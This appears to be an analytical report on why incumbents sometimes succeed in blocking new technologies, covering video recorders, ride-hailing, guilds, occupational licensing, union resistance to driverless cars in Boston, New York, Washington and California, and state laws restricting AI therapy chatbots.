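In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Sony could keep selling its home video recorder. It held that a company may sell a copying device if the device is capable of substantial uses that do not infringe copyright. Most owners recorded programmes to watch later and then taped over them. The Court held that recording for this purpose was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, because the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them. Some copyright holders did not object, including Fred Rogers, who testified that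 he was glad for families to record his popular children's programme.

The video recorder created the studios' largest market, though they had tried to suppress it and predicted that it would ruin them. They sold films on cassette, first mainly to rental shops and then to the public, and by the late 1980s they earned more from home video than from American cinemas. Their mistake was understandable, since in 1976 no rental business existed and the only visible use of the recorder was copying.

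One more vote for the studios would have changed the result, so the case does not show that their campaign was bound to fail. But the campaign lasted eight years, and Sony and its competitors kept selling recorders throughout. About one American household in ten had a recorder by the time of the ruling, and about one in five had one a year later. Congress never passed the royalty.

The music industry did better against digital audio tape, which made perfect copies of recordings. It delayed sales by threatening to sue before many Americans had bought a machine. In 1992 Congress imposed a royalty on digital audio recorders and blank media, and required the recorders to include a device that limited repeated copying. The format never became popular, but its high price probably contributed, so the delay and the law may not have been decisive.

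### Taxis against ride-hailing

Taxi owners had a legal advantage over the studios and the knitters, because most large cities already limited the number of taxis. In New York, the right to run one yellow cab sold for more than $1 million at its peak around 2014. From 2012, Uber and Lyft let people use their phones to hail private drivers who held no such right. Taxi owners could therefore ask officials to enforce existing law instead of seeking a new one.

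Attempts to block ride-hailing companies failed in most of the United States. California's regulator first fined the companies, then in 2013 created a new type of licence for them, with rules on insurance and criminal-record checks. Nearly every state had passed a similar law by 2017. The companies usually began operating first and negotiated afterwards, when they already had customers they could ask for support. When New York's mayor proposed to cap the number of ride-hailing cars in 2015, Uber changed its app to show customers the 25-minute waits that it said the cap would cause, and the city dropped the plan within days.

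New York adopted a cap three years later. By then the city had about 80,000 ride-hailing cars, traffic had slowed and several taxi and car-service drivers had killed themselves. Uber's drivers had been the newcomers in 2012, but they had since become incumbents, and many also supported the cap because each new driver reduced their earnings.

In South Korea, an attempt to block a new transport service succeeded. Tada launched in Seoul in October 2018, using a legal exemption that let rental firms supply a driver with vans of 11 to 15 seats. It was in effect a taxi service, and it attracted about 1.7 million users with some 1,500 vans. Taxi drivers, who numbered about 250,000 nationwide, protested in the streets. Many owner-drivers had paid tens of millions of won for licences that Tada did not need, so their complaint about unequal rules was fair, whether or not closing Tada was the right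 remedy.

Prosecutors charged Tada's managers with running an illegal taxi business, and a Seoul court acquitted them in February 2020. Two weeks later the National Assembly changed the law, limiting the exemption to tourist trips of at least six hours and to journeys that began or ended at an airport or port. Tada closed its main service in April, a few days before a general election.

| Place | What the authorities did | What followed |
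|---|---|---|
| California | Created a licence for ride-hailing companies in 2013 | Uber and Lyft expanded |
| Austin, Texas | Voters kept fingerprint checks for drivers in 2016; the state overrode them in 2017 | Uber and Lyft left, then returned |
| New York City | Dropped a cap on cars in 2015, adopted one in 2018 | The companies stayed, with a limit on new cars |
| Denmark | Required meters and seat sensors in 2017 | Uber left, and returned in 2025 with a taxi company as partner |
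| Japan | Kept its ban on paid rides in private cars until 2024, then allowed some | Taxi companies manage the drivers |
| South Korea | Closed the van exemption in 2020 | Tada ended its main service |

Having many users does not guarantee that a newcomer will win a vote. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on the campaign in Austin, but voters sided with the city. The companies eventually won through preemption, when the Texas legislature overrode the city. Korean taxi drivers, by contrast, could appeal to a national legislature, whose decision no higher government could reverse.

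### Rulers who fear losing power

Economists have offered several explanations for why only some groups can block a technology. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) first asked why a group powerful enough to stop a profitable new technology would do so, when it could share in the larger gains by allowing the technology and taxing it. A group that expects to keep its power should therefore have little reason to block anything much better than what it already has.

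Their answer is that new technology can change who holds power. They asked readers to imagine a monopolist who also controls the government and faces a rival with a better technology. The monopolist will block the rival if

(*q* − *s*)*T* + *P* − *sR* > *C*

Here *q* is the monopolist's chance of keeping power after blocking the technology, and *s* is the chance after allowing it. *T* is what the monopolist can take from citizens while in power, *P* is the profit from the old technology, *R* is the revenue from taxing the new one, and *C* is the cost of blocking.

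Suppose that *T* is 100, *P* is 20, *R* is 30 and *C* is 5. If the monopolist is certain to keep power either way, *q* and *s* are both 1 and the left side is 20 − 30, or −10, so the monopolist has no reason to block. Now suppose that, with the same values for *T*, *P*, *R* and *C*, the technology would enrich the monopolist's opponents, so that the chance of keeping power is 0.9 with blocking and 0.6 without. The left side becomes 30 + 20 − 18, or 32, which is well above the cost of blocking.

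*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) extends the argument to political competition. Rulers who face strong competition adopt new technology because citizens would otherwise replace them, and rulers whose power is very secure adopt it because they can keep the proceeds. Rulers between these extremes block it because they have a hold on power and fear losing it.

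Acemoglu and Robinson used the model to explain the spread of railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, while the Russian empire had 501 and the Habsburg empire 1,357. Landowners in all four stood to lose from industry, since factories drew workers off the land and raised wages. In Britain and Germany they expected to remain influential and did not resist. In Russia and Austria-Hungary the rulers feared that railways would bring revolution. Russia changed its policy after losing the Crimean War, when its rulers began to see backwardness as the greater danger. Acemoglu and Robinson called their explanation speculative, and four cases that differed in many other ways are too few to confirm it.

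The theory easily explains the Luddites, who lost income but had no power to protect it. It explains margarine less well, because dairy farmers sought prohibition as well as taxes even though they did not fear losing their political influence to margarine makers. One reason may be that an interest group cannot collect a tax for itself and has to trust later legislators to pass the money on. In 2016, Massachusetts tried compensation by charging ride-hailing companies 20 cents a trip and setting aside 5 cents of it to help the taxi industry. The taxi share was to last only about five years. Incumbents who expect such promises to lapse have good reason to prefer a ban.

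### Guilds and the size of the market

In *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, Desmet and Parente (2013) looked at the strength of the firms that opposed the guilds, associations of craftsmen that controlled who could practise a trade in European towns and often kept out labour-saving machines. They argued that growing markets would have weakened the guilds even without the influence of Enlightenment thinkers. Many historians hold that guilds lost power in the eighteenth century because these thinkers persuaded governments that new technology benefited society.

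In one economic model, a larger market supports more competing products. Competition lowers the profit on each item, so firms must grow and sell more items to cover their fixed costs. A large firm can spread the cost of a new machine over more output, so it gains more from the machine and can afford to spend more on overcoming workers' opposition. It can lobby the government, pay the workers to accept the change, or move production to the countryside, beyond the reach of the workers' guild.

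Suppose a machine costs £100 and saves £1 on each item, and overcoming the guild costs another £50. A firm that sells 80 items would save less than the machine costs, so it won't buy one and its workers have no reason to organise. A firm that sells 120 would gain £20, which is less than the £50 needed to overcome a guild, so its workers can form one and block the machine. A firm that sells 200 would gain £100, so it can overcome the guild and still profit. Resistance should therefore succeed most often in medium-sized markets.

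Desmet and Parente tested this with records of 1,385 Italian guilds in 55 cities from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century. Until about 1750, cities with guilds had a little over 35,000 inhabitants on average, compared with around 10,000 in cities without them. When guilds later disappeared, their cities had about 45,000 inhabitants on average. In a statistical model that allowed for changes over time, a city's chance of having a guild first rose with population and then fell.

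These results may appear to support the theory more strongly than they do. The data record whether a city had guilds, but not whether those guilds blocked any machine. Population figures exist for only about one year in each century, and Desmet and Parente estimated the years between. The decline in large cities also became statistically uncertain in some versions of the analysis that compared cities within the same state. Governments abolished 90 per cent of the guilds whose cause of ending is known. In Padua, 32 of the 46 guilds closed between 1805 and 1807, as the city passed under Napoleon's rule. Desmet and Parente replied that governments could abolish guilds only because industry had already outgrown them, but a foreign conqueror could abolish guilds before that happened.

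Restrictions are harder to maintain when customers can buy from a producer who does not have to obey them. In the Flemish town of Oudenaarde in 1541, master tapestry makers, who sold abroad, employed around 30 people each, while tailors and bakers, who sold locally and under stricter guild rules, employed one or two apprentices. Wool workers in the west of England kept out new machinery that Yorkshire manufacturers adopted, and their region lost its lead in the trade. According to a VoxEU column, unions in American iron mines relaxed their work rules in the 1980s after Brazilian mines began to undercut the American ones. Restrictions therefore protect taxi drivers better than miners, because taxi rides cannot be imported.

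### The race between regulators and a new industry

Acemoglu and Robinson treated the newcomer's future power as a threat that rulers could foresee. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) considered what happens when governments do not yet know whether they should restrict the newcomer. People often discover a technology's harms only by using it widely. But the industry that sells the technology grows as more people use it, and it can turn its market power into political power. By the time a regulator knows which rule would be best, the industry may be able to block that rule.

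Callander listed four things that give an interest group influence over politicians:

- the number of votes in the industry and among its suppliers and customers;
- how sympathetic the public finds its message;
- its money;
- where its votes are, given the rules of the election.

An industry can be rich and still lack some of these. Cryptocurrency companies became the largest political donors in the 2024 American elections, but they employed few people.

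Callander was concerned with regulators who want to serve the public, but incumbents also have to act before a technology gains supporters. Ranchers obtained bans on cultivated meat when only a few restaurants had served it, so the producers had hardly any workers or customers to defend them. California's taxi owners, by contrast, faced ride-hailing companies that had gained a large following within about a year of launching. An early ban is easier to pass, but legislators who act early know less about the harm they are supposed to prevent. Incumbents with a weak safety argument therefore have a reason to hurry, as do people with a sound one.

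The argument also predicts that successful newcomers will use politics against whoever comes next. Uber's support in 2026 for a union that wants to slow driverless cars is an example. Callander also expected the first firms in an industry to lobby for standards that suit their own approach, which may discourage later firms from trying a better one. But his chapter has no data and gives no way to tell how quickly market power becomes political power in a particular industry.

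### Statistical evidence on lobbies and the spread of technology

Individual cases cannot show whether lobbies slow new technologies in general. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (working paper 2005, journal version 2009), Comin and Hobijn studied the question using data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over about two centuries. They had no record of lobbying itself, so they looked for a pattern that only lobbying would be likely to produce.

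Comin and Hobijn reasoned that the makers of an old product gain from a barrier only if the old product is nearly as good as the new one. Even a heavy tax on the telegraph would not have saved couriers, because the telegraph cut the time needed to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes. Steamships, however, were only about 20 per cent faster than the best sailing ships as late as 1893, so the owners of sailing ships might have kept customers if a government had hindered steamships. Comin and Hobijn sorted the technologies into those with a close predecessor and those without.

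They expected politicians to put up barriers more readily under military rule, in less democratic countries, where courts were weak, and where the legislature faced few constraints. If lobbying affects adoption, these conditions should slow technologies with a close predecessor more than other technologies. A country that is simply poor or badly run should be slow to adopt both kinds.

The data showed the expected pattern for all four conditions. In the 2006 version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn estimated that the effect accounted for about half of the variation in how far technologies with a close predecessor had spread, after adjusting for differences between technologies and periods. That is a large effect, but they inferred it from political institutions and did not measure the results of any campaign.

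The result for courts disappeared in several checks. When Comin and Hobijn used only changes within countries over time, the results for democracy and military rule shrank by about half and were no longer statistically reliable in the main version, while the result for legislatures held up. Sorting the technologies also required judgement. Radio and television, for instance, were little better than newspapers at getting people to remember advertisements, but they added sound and pictures.

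A larger limitation is that only one of the study's 20 technologies, the industrial robot, was mainly a way to save labour. The study is therefore better evidence about threatened firms, such as steelmakers and shipping lines, than about threatened workers, such as knitters and taxi drivers. It still suggests that incumbents have the best chance against a rival that is only somewhat better than they are, and that their chance should shrink as the rival improves.

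### Statistical evidence on professional licensing

Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) examined organised workers directly in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, a working paper revised in June 2026. They recorded when each of 48 states began to regulate each of more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. This allowed them to compare states that had regulated an occupation with states that had not yet done so.

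To test the effect of organisation, researchers collected the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, including doctors, lawyers, nurses and accountants. Within five years after an association was founded, the chance that the state regulated the occupation rose by about 20 percentage points compared with states that had no association. The chance had not been rising unusually in the years just before, which makes it less likely that associations formed where a law was already coming. This is the kind of evidence Stigler found missing in 1971, although it shows what associations achieve, not why people join them.

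Founding national associations had no comparable effect, and neither did state associations of civil engineers. The civil engineers' national society at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills, and an organisation helps to obtain a restriction only if its leaders want one.

Occupations that faced more competition from immigrants were also more likely to become regulated between 1870 and 1940. To keep local demand for workers from distorting the result, Carollo and colleagues predicted the number of immigrants in each occupation from where earlier migrants from the same countries had settled and what work they did elsewhere. One additional predicted immigrant per native worker over five years raised the chance of regulation by about 11 per cent. Many early licensing laws required American citizenship or knowledge of English.

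In the same study, Carollo and colleagues found strong evidence that public safety shaped licensing. They scored occupations by how much damage a mistake could do, how complex the work was and how closely workers dealt with the public. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on potential damage was about 7 percentage points more likely to be regulated in 2020, and the result for complexity was almost the same. States also tended to regulate the riskier occupations first. Consumers rarely campaigned for licensing. Carollo and colleagues' explanation is that a profession gains from rules that make customers trust its work, as well as from rules that keep competitors out.

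Over time, licensing spread to occupations where the safety case for it was weaker. States or courts permanently ended fewer than 5 per cent of licensing policies, often after the occupation had nearly vanished, as with horseshoers and watchmakers. Restrictions also spread between neighbouring states. From 1980 to 2020, a state had about a 1 per cent chance each year of starting to regulate an occupation, and that chance was about 1.5 percentage points higher if all its neighbours already regulated it.

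Licensing laws restrict other people who want to do the work, but a profession may find it harder to exclude a machine that customers can use at home. The nine occupations in the test of associations were mostly well-established professions, so weaker groups might gain less from organising. The study explains why states adopted licensing but does not show which licences benefit the public, and a law that covers risky work may still require more training than is needed for safety.

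### What predicts success

Seven conditions help explain the outcomes so far. The licensing data provide direct statistical support for the first and third, while the evidence for the rest comes more from individual cases and models.

- The incumbents are already organised. A group that must first recruit members and collect money may still be doing so when the newcomer has become popular. State associations obtained licensing within a few years, whereas the knitters could not even form a legal union.
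- The law already gives them control over entry. Taxi owners could ask for enforcement of existing limits, and a legislature that did nothing would help them. The film studios had to persuade judges to extend copyright to a new machine.
- They have a believable safety argument. It need not be correct to help them politically, but states have regulated dangerous work earlier and more widely. The studios could point only to their own losses.
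- Their members live where the decision is made. A legislator with thousands of drivers in the district has more to fear from them than from the same number spread across the country. A local victory is vulnerable if a higher government can override it, as Texas did in Austin.
- The newcomer grows slowly. Slow growth gives incumbents time to act before the new industry has employees, donors and suppliers in many districts. Regulators gain time to study it as well.
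- Few people use the technology yet. Someone who has never had a video recorder will hardly notice a royalty on it, while an owner may object to losing something familiar. A large advantage over the old product makes this opposition stronger.
- The incumbents cannot own the technology or profit from it. Those who can may drop their opposition or seek control instead of a ban. Japanese taxi companies accepted private drivers under their own management, and the studios came to depend on video. Workers often lack this choice even when their employers have it, so the two may part company.

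Some of these conditions can favor a block while others work against it. Tada grew quickly and had far more users than Korea had taxi drivers. But its riders had other ways to get around, the drivers' livelihoods were at stake in an election year, and Tada's whole business depended on one exemption that the legislature could close.

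## Who is shaping the rules on driverless cars and trucks?

According to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026), Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was operating in ten American cities by June 2026. It was not operating in New York, Boston or Washington, D.C., where no law lets a company carry passengers in a car with nobody at the wheel. That restriction stays unless legislators act, which gives drivers there the same advantage that taxi owners once had over ride-hailing companies. The truck drivers' union in California lost that advantage when the state lifted its ban on driverless trucks in April 2026, and the union went to court.

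### Massachusetts and Boston

The Massachusetts provision was meant for the Mass Wins Act, Governor Maura Healey's economic development bill. Her economic development secretary, Eric Paley, discussed it with labour leaders in April and May 2026. According to *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (Bennett, 2026), they replied that it could eliminate union jobs and spread to trucking and public transport. Healey filed the bill without the provision, and neither chamber of the legislature added it. Bennett and Wilkins both retell a Boston Globe report of 30 November, so they are not independent sources.

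Wilkins gives much of the credit to the App Drivers Union, but the timing suggests that older unions mattered at least as much. Trucking and transit workers already had unions when Paley's meetings began in April, while the app drivers voted to form theirs only in May, according to *‘This affects our income’* (Adame, 2026). Healey faced re-election that November, and Mark Fagan, a transport specialist at Harvard, told the Globe that unions are a substantial voting bloc.

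Unions have continued to oppose driverless vehicles. *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that several groups testified before a transportation committee in October about the vehicles' economic and safety risks. Boston city councillors had proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would require a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle.

### New York

In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis in New York State outside New York City. She withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Popa attributes Waymo's exclusion from the city to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions.

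Waymo and Uber are well-funded opponents. They spent more than $15 million lobbying New York State officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying*). However, an Uber-backed group that wanted changes to car insurance reported spending $12.7 million, so the total is a poor guide to the companies' spending on driverless cars. In September, Waymo backed a new campaign group that recruited well-known New York political figures and presented its case as one about traffic safety (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). Waymo was also looking for what Yandle calls Baptists, allies who support a policy on moral or public-interest grounds.

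### Washington, D.C.

Washington came closest to a compromise. It currently allows companies to test driverless cars only with an operator on board. On 1 May 2026, three city council members introduced a bill to permit commercial service. Their leader, Charles Allen, did not want Washington to be the last city to have driverless cars, according to Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*.

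The D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) would charge an operator $1 million to apply and $5 million for a three-year permit, and would limit it to 200 cars before 2028. For a fleet of 200 cars, those fees come to $10,000 per car per year over the three years. A tax of 15 cents a mile would add $7,500 a year for a car that drove 50,000 miles. The council would spend the money on public transport and on training for taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

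Unions, ride-hailing drivers and some advocacy groups were the main opponents of D.C.'s autonomous vehicle bill at a hearing on 13 July, according to *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026). They raised concerns about safety and the jobs of about 35,000 gig workers. Driverless-car companies supported the bill but disliked its tax, its cap and its ban on paid rides until 2028.

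Groups that don't represent professional drivers also wanted limits. The Washington Area Bicyclist Association praised the bill's caution in its testimony and listed congestion and equal access among its concerns (WABA, 2026). The local Sierra Club told the council that driverless cars might be safer than human-driven ride-hailing, but it wanted stronger terms on transit, traffic and privacy (James, 2026, *DC Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Needs Stronger Protections for Transit, Traffic Congestion*).

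In October, Janeese Lewis George, a council member and the presumptive next mayor, said that rushing to legalise driverless cars was irresponsible when AI was expected to displace workers. Prince Of Petworth's *JLG* (2026) reprinted her statement, which began with the city's "jobs crisis". On 12 November the council's transportation committee killed the bill, as FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (2026) records. The bill's provisions on drivers' organising rights and remote operators' licences were lost too, and the old rule, which is stricter than anything in the bill, remains in force.

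### California's trucks

*Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that California had been the only state to prohibit large self-driving vehicles, partly because unions had objected for years to the loss of jobs. The legislature twice passed bills to require a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that allow the trucks.

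The California Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, sued the department and other state agencies on 5 August. They argue that the state adopted the rules improperly, and they want the court to stop the department from enforcing them. They call the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs. Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, reports the union's estimate that about 400,000 people would eventually lose their jobs, with no date given. The court could find that the department failed to follow proper procedure without deciding whether the trucks are safe. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide how firmly to defend the rules.

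### Why Uber wants human drivers on its rivals' apps

Uber takes a commission on rides and owns no leading driverless technology. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020 for about $4 billion, little more than half of its value a year earlier, according to Sellers, who summarises a Financial Times report. Uber can take a share of the fare for a driverless ride if the passenger books through its app, but not if the passenger uses Waymo's.

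In New Jersey and Washington, Uber has lobbied for what it calls a hybrid network, in which any company that offers driverless rides must also offer rides with human drivers. Lobbyists proposed one New Jersey draft that would have had humans handle 85 per cent of rides for three years, according to *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (Popa, 2026), which relies on documents that Wired obtained. The Financial Times also reported the figure and described the three years as a pilot period.

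The quota would barely affect Uber. Driverless cars provide less than 0.5 per cent of its trips, so it could expand them thirtyfold before reaching the limit of 15 per cent. Waymo has no network of human drivers. For every 15 driverless rides it would need 85 with a driver, so it would have to build a second business almost six times as large as its driverless one, or offer its rides through the app of a company that already has drivers. As with Yandle's scrubbers, Uber supports a rule that requires something it already has and Waymo lacks.

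Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) argues for hybrid networks of human drivers and driverless cars because human drivers can keep working when bad weather or a blackout stops driverless cars, serve neighbourhoods that those cars do not reach, and help passengers who cannot get into a car alone. Uber also expects hybrid networks to reduce congestion, because human drivers go home when demand falls, while empty driverless cars may keep circling as long as they cover their running costs.

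Uber also reports that its drivers' hourly earnings fell in 2025 in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where they compete with separate driverless fleets, and stayed steady in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where riders can book driverless cars through Uber. These are Uber's own figures, and the two groups of cities may differ in other ways, such as the number of driverless cars. Uber concedes that drivers in many cities may eventually get fewer trips even on a hybrid network, so its proposal would delay their losses more than prevent them.

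The arguments about weather and access could justify a duty to provide backup service or to cover every district, but they do not justify requiring a human driver for 85 per cent of rides. Waymo replies that it already operates alongside human-driven services in several cities without such a rule.

Uber is also preparing for a driverless business. It has committed more than $10 billion to vehicles and stakes in driverless-car companies, according to Sellers. The carmaker Rivian has promised not to supply driverless cars to Uber's ride-hailing competitors for a set period, Fortune (2026) reports, and Uber hopes to have Rivian's cars in 25 cities by 2031. Uber's interests match the drivers' only while a competitor is ahead in driverless cars. Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, told the Financial Times that pressure from Uber and the unions had helped to delay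 driverless cars, but that his union was not counting on Uber's support to last.

### The unions' case

The argument about jobs is the most direct, and Uber's own figures support it. In California, one driverless car does the work of about four Uber drivers, because the car is available most of the day and most drivers work part-time. At that rate, one operator with 200 cars in Washington would do the work of about 800 drivers, or 2 per cent of the city's gig workers. That loss is modest, but the proposed cap would have allowed expansion from 2028. Drivers would lose work to a change that mainly benefits passengers and the company, and many have car loans to repay.

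When a city loses power, human drivers make separate decisions, but hundreds of driverless cars with the same software may all stop at once. This happened to Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025. A stalled car can block a fire engine without directly hurting anyone, so it would not appear in a comparison of injury crashes. Federal investigators have also found that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

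Liability can be harder to settle without a driver, since the owner, the software company and the manufacturer can blame each other. The Washington bill would have protected injured people without requiring a human driver. It treated the company that held the permit as the licensed driver, and it barred companies from making passengers give up their right to sue as a condition of service.

The unions also want rules for people who assist the cars remotely. Waymo told the US Senate in February 2026 that some of its remote staff work in the Philippines. A driving licence is a sensible requirement for someone who steers a car remotely. It is less relevant for someone who only gives the software information, such as whether a lane is closed, while the software keeps control. Training and limits on response time would address that work more directly.

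### What the crash data show

The newest comparison comes from critics of driverless cars. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College in New York, led by former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles. They retracted the study after Waymo pointed out serious errors. According to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*, their revised version found that Waymo had 62 per cent fewer crashes with an injury and 87 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death.

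Schwartz remains sceptical of driverless cars, so the revision is unlikely to reflect a bias in Waymo's favour. The comparison with taxis and ride-hailing cars is also useful, because those are the cars Waymo would replace. But Waymo does not run a driverless service in New York, so its record comes from other cities, with different streets, speeds and weather.

Waymo's researchers had published a larger, peer-reviewed study in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles that the cars drove without a person at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The researchers compared the cars' crash rates with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. The first figure is imprecise because crashes this severe are rare. Waymo had an interest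 in the result, but companies must report such crashes to federal regulators, so outsiders can check much of the data.

The two studies support the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the streets where they operate. They do not show that another company's cars are equally safe, or how Waymo's cars would perform in a Boston winter.

We can conclude even less about trucks from Waymo's study, because Waymo collected the miles on city streets, while driverless trucks mostly use motorways. A loaded truck may also weigh 20 times as much as a car and needs far longer to stop. In *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, Chenoweth (2026) reports that the industry argues driverless trucks can save lives and ease a shortage of drivers, while critics call them dangerous.

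A fleet of driverless trucks would need to cover about 175 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone could be reasonably confident that it was safer than trucks with human drivers. Large trucks in the United States are involved in roughly 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have an average of about three fatal crashes over 175 million miles, and about a 5 per cent chance (*e*⁻³) of having none. Less serious crashes are more common and can provide evidence sooner, but a truck that avoids minor collisions may not avoid the worst ones.

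### Would the rules loosen if the vehicles proved safer?

One way to examine a safety rule is to ask whether it would change with the evidence. A rule based on safety should loosen for vehicles that prove safer than human drivers and tighten for those that prove more dangerous.

| Rule or demand | Would it loosen with better safety evidence? |
|---|---|
| Present rules in New York and Washington | No. A legislature would have to change the law |
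| Safety operator in every vehicle, proposed in Boston | No |
| Humans drive 85 per cent of rides, proposed in New Jersey | No. The quota would last three years whatever the crash rate |
| Cap of 200 cars per operator, in the failed Washington bill | No. From 2028 it depended on a plan for parking, empty trips and access |
| Tax of 15 cents a mile, in the same bill | No. It was aimed at traffic and empty trips |
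| Permit refused if cars are riskier than an average human driver, in the same bill | Yes |
| California's truck rules of April 2026 | Partly. Companies move through stages of testing before deployment |
| Return to California's truck ban, if the Teamsters win | No. The state would have to adopt new rules |

A rule that fails this test may still be justified. The mileage tax was meant to reduce traffic, and a safer car takes up just as much road. Lewis George openly gave jobs as her reason for delay, and crash data can't show how much a city should do for its drivers. The test is a fair challenge to people who defend a fixed human-driver requirement mainly on safety grounds.

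The New Jersey quota limits driverless cars that are safer than human drivers and admits ones that are more dangerous. Suppose human drivers have 10 injury crashes per million rides and driverless cars have 3.8, which is 62 per cent fewer. With humans driving 85 per cent of rides, the average is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 3.8, or about 9.1, so passengers get less than a sixth of the possible improvement. If another company's cars were three times as dangerous as human drivers, the quota would still let them provide 15 per cent of rides, and the average would rise to 13. A performance standard would admit the safer cars and exclude the more dangerous ones.

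The Washington bill contained such a standard. It allowed the city to refuse a permit if there was an unreasonable risk, defined as a danger of injury or death greater than that from "a human driver of average competence". This is hard to measure over the 250,000 miles of local testing that the bill required before a first permit. If an average driver had four injury crashes per million miles, a company whose cars were equally safe would expect only one in that distance, and could easily have none or two by chance. The bill partly addressed this by letting the city consider a company's record elsewhere.

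A good standard would also need to count how often cars block ambulances or fail during blackouts, since cars that rarely crash can still do both. Regulators also need the power to act on poor safety results. California used this power in October 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Waymo, which had a better record, kept operating.

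### What separates the states that admitted driverless cars

Driverless vehicles were legal in about half the country by May 2026, while bills had stalled in at least eight states, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026).

| Place | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Governor, by executive order, then the legislature in 2021 | Driverless service allowed |
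| Texas | Legislature, in 2017 | Allowed, and cities may not impose their own rules |
| California | State agencies, under a law of 2012 | Taxis allowed; trucks since April 2026, now in court |
| Massachusetts | Governor, after meeting unions in 2026 | Proposal dropped |
| New York | Governor and legislature, in 2026 | Proposal withdrawn |
| Washington, D.C. | Council committee, in November 2026 | Bill rejected |

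Union strength explains part of the pattern. About one in five workers in New York belongs to a union, compared with about one in twenty in Texas. But California has strong unions too, and San Francisco was among the first cities with a large driverless service.

Timing probably matters more. Harry Hartfield, who directs Uber's policy on driverless vehicles, told Axios that no new law on them had passed in five years. Most of the states that allowed driverless cars therefore did so before many people had ridden in one, when the loss of driving jobs still seemed distant. Callander's theory describes a new industry that grows too powerful to regulate, but the driverless-car companies won permission before they were large, and drivers organised against them once the threat was visible.

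Who makes the decision also matters. California's legislature left the decision to specialist agencies in 2012, which have since approved services over the objections of unions and San Francisco's officials. In Massachusetts, New York and Washington, elected politicians had to approve a new law in public while drivers campaigned against it. Texas removed another obstacle by overriding its cities, as it had done for Uber and Lyft.

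These comparisons cannot isolate a single cause. Arizona and Texas have wide roads and little snow, so officials in New York or Boston could reasonably want more evidence regardless of what the unions said. But the bill that failed in Washington would have let officials judge safety from each company's record, and the debate over it was also about jobs. Congress could still change the rules nationwide. Axios reported in May that a highway funding bill might include rules on driverless vehicles. Depending on its wording, the bill could override state and local decisions in the places where drivers have won.

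## What have doctors and therapists done to limit medical AI?

Between June 2025 and June 2026, seven American states passed laws restricting AI therapy. States already reserve psychotherapy for people with a professional licence, so legislators only had to extend an existing rule to machines. This gave therapists an advantage over drivers, since almost anyone with a driving licence can carry passengers for Uber. Doctors have the same advantage, and they have mostly defended existing law instead of seeking new bans.

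### The state laws on AI therapy

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, whatever the means, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). These professionals may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing and, with the client's consent, for supplementary tasks such as keeping notes and tracking progress. AI may not conduct the therapeutic conversation. Violators face fines of up to $10,000.

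The Illinois agency that enforces the law said it was aimed at protecting patients from unregulated AI products and "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers. An official can sincerely hold both aims, but they lead to different rules, because a safe and effective chatbot is less dangerous to patients but more threatening to jobs.

Nevada's law, which took effect a month before Illinois acted, bars companies from programming an AI system to do the work of a mental health professional and from claiming that it can. Therapists may use AI only for administrative tasks, and they must check the accuracy of anything it compiles.

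Five more states followed in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026).

| State | In force | Main prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | AI systems that provide mental health care or claim to |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Therapy by anyone except a licensed professional |
| Vermont | June 2026 | AI that delivers mental health services independently |
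| Tennessee | July 2026 | AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | July 2026 | AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | August 2026 | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by therapists |
| Rhode Island | January 2027 | Therapy by anyone except a licensed professional, and independent treatment decisions by AI |

Tennessee's law is the mildest of the seven. Like the early laws against selling margarine as butter, it bans a deception but not the product. The other six reserve at least part of the work for people.

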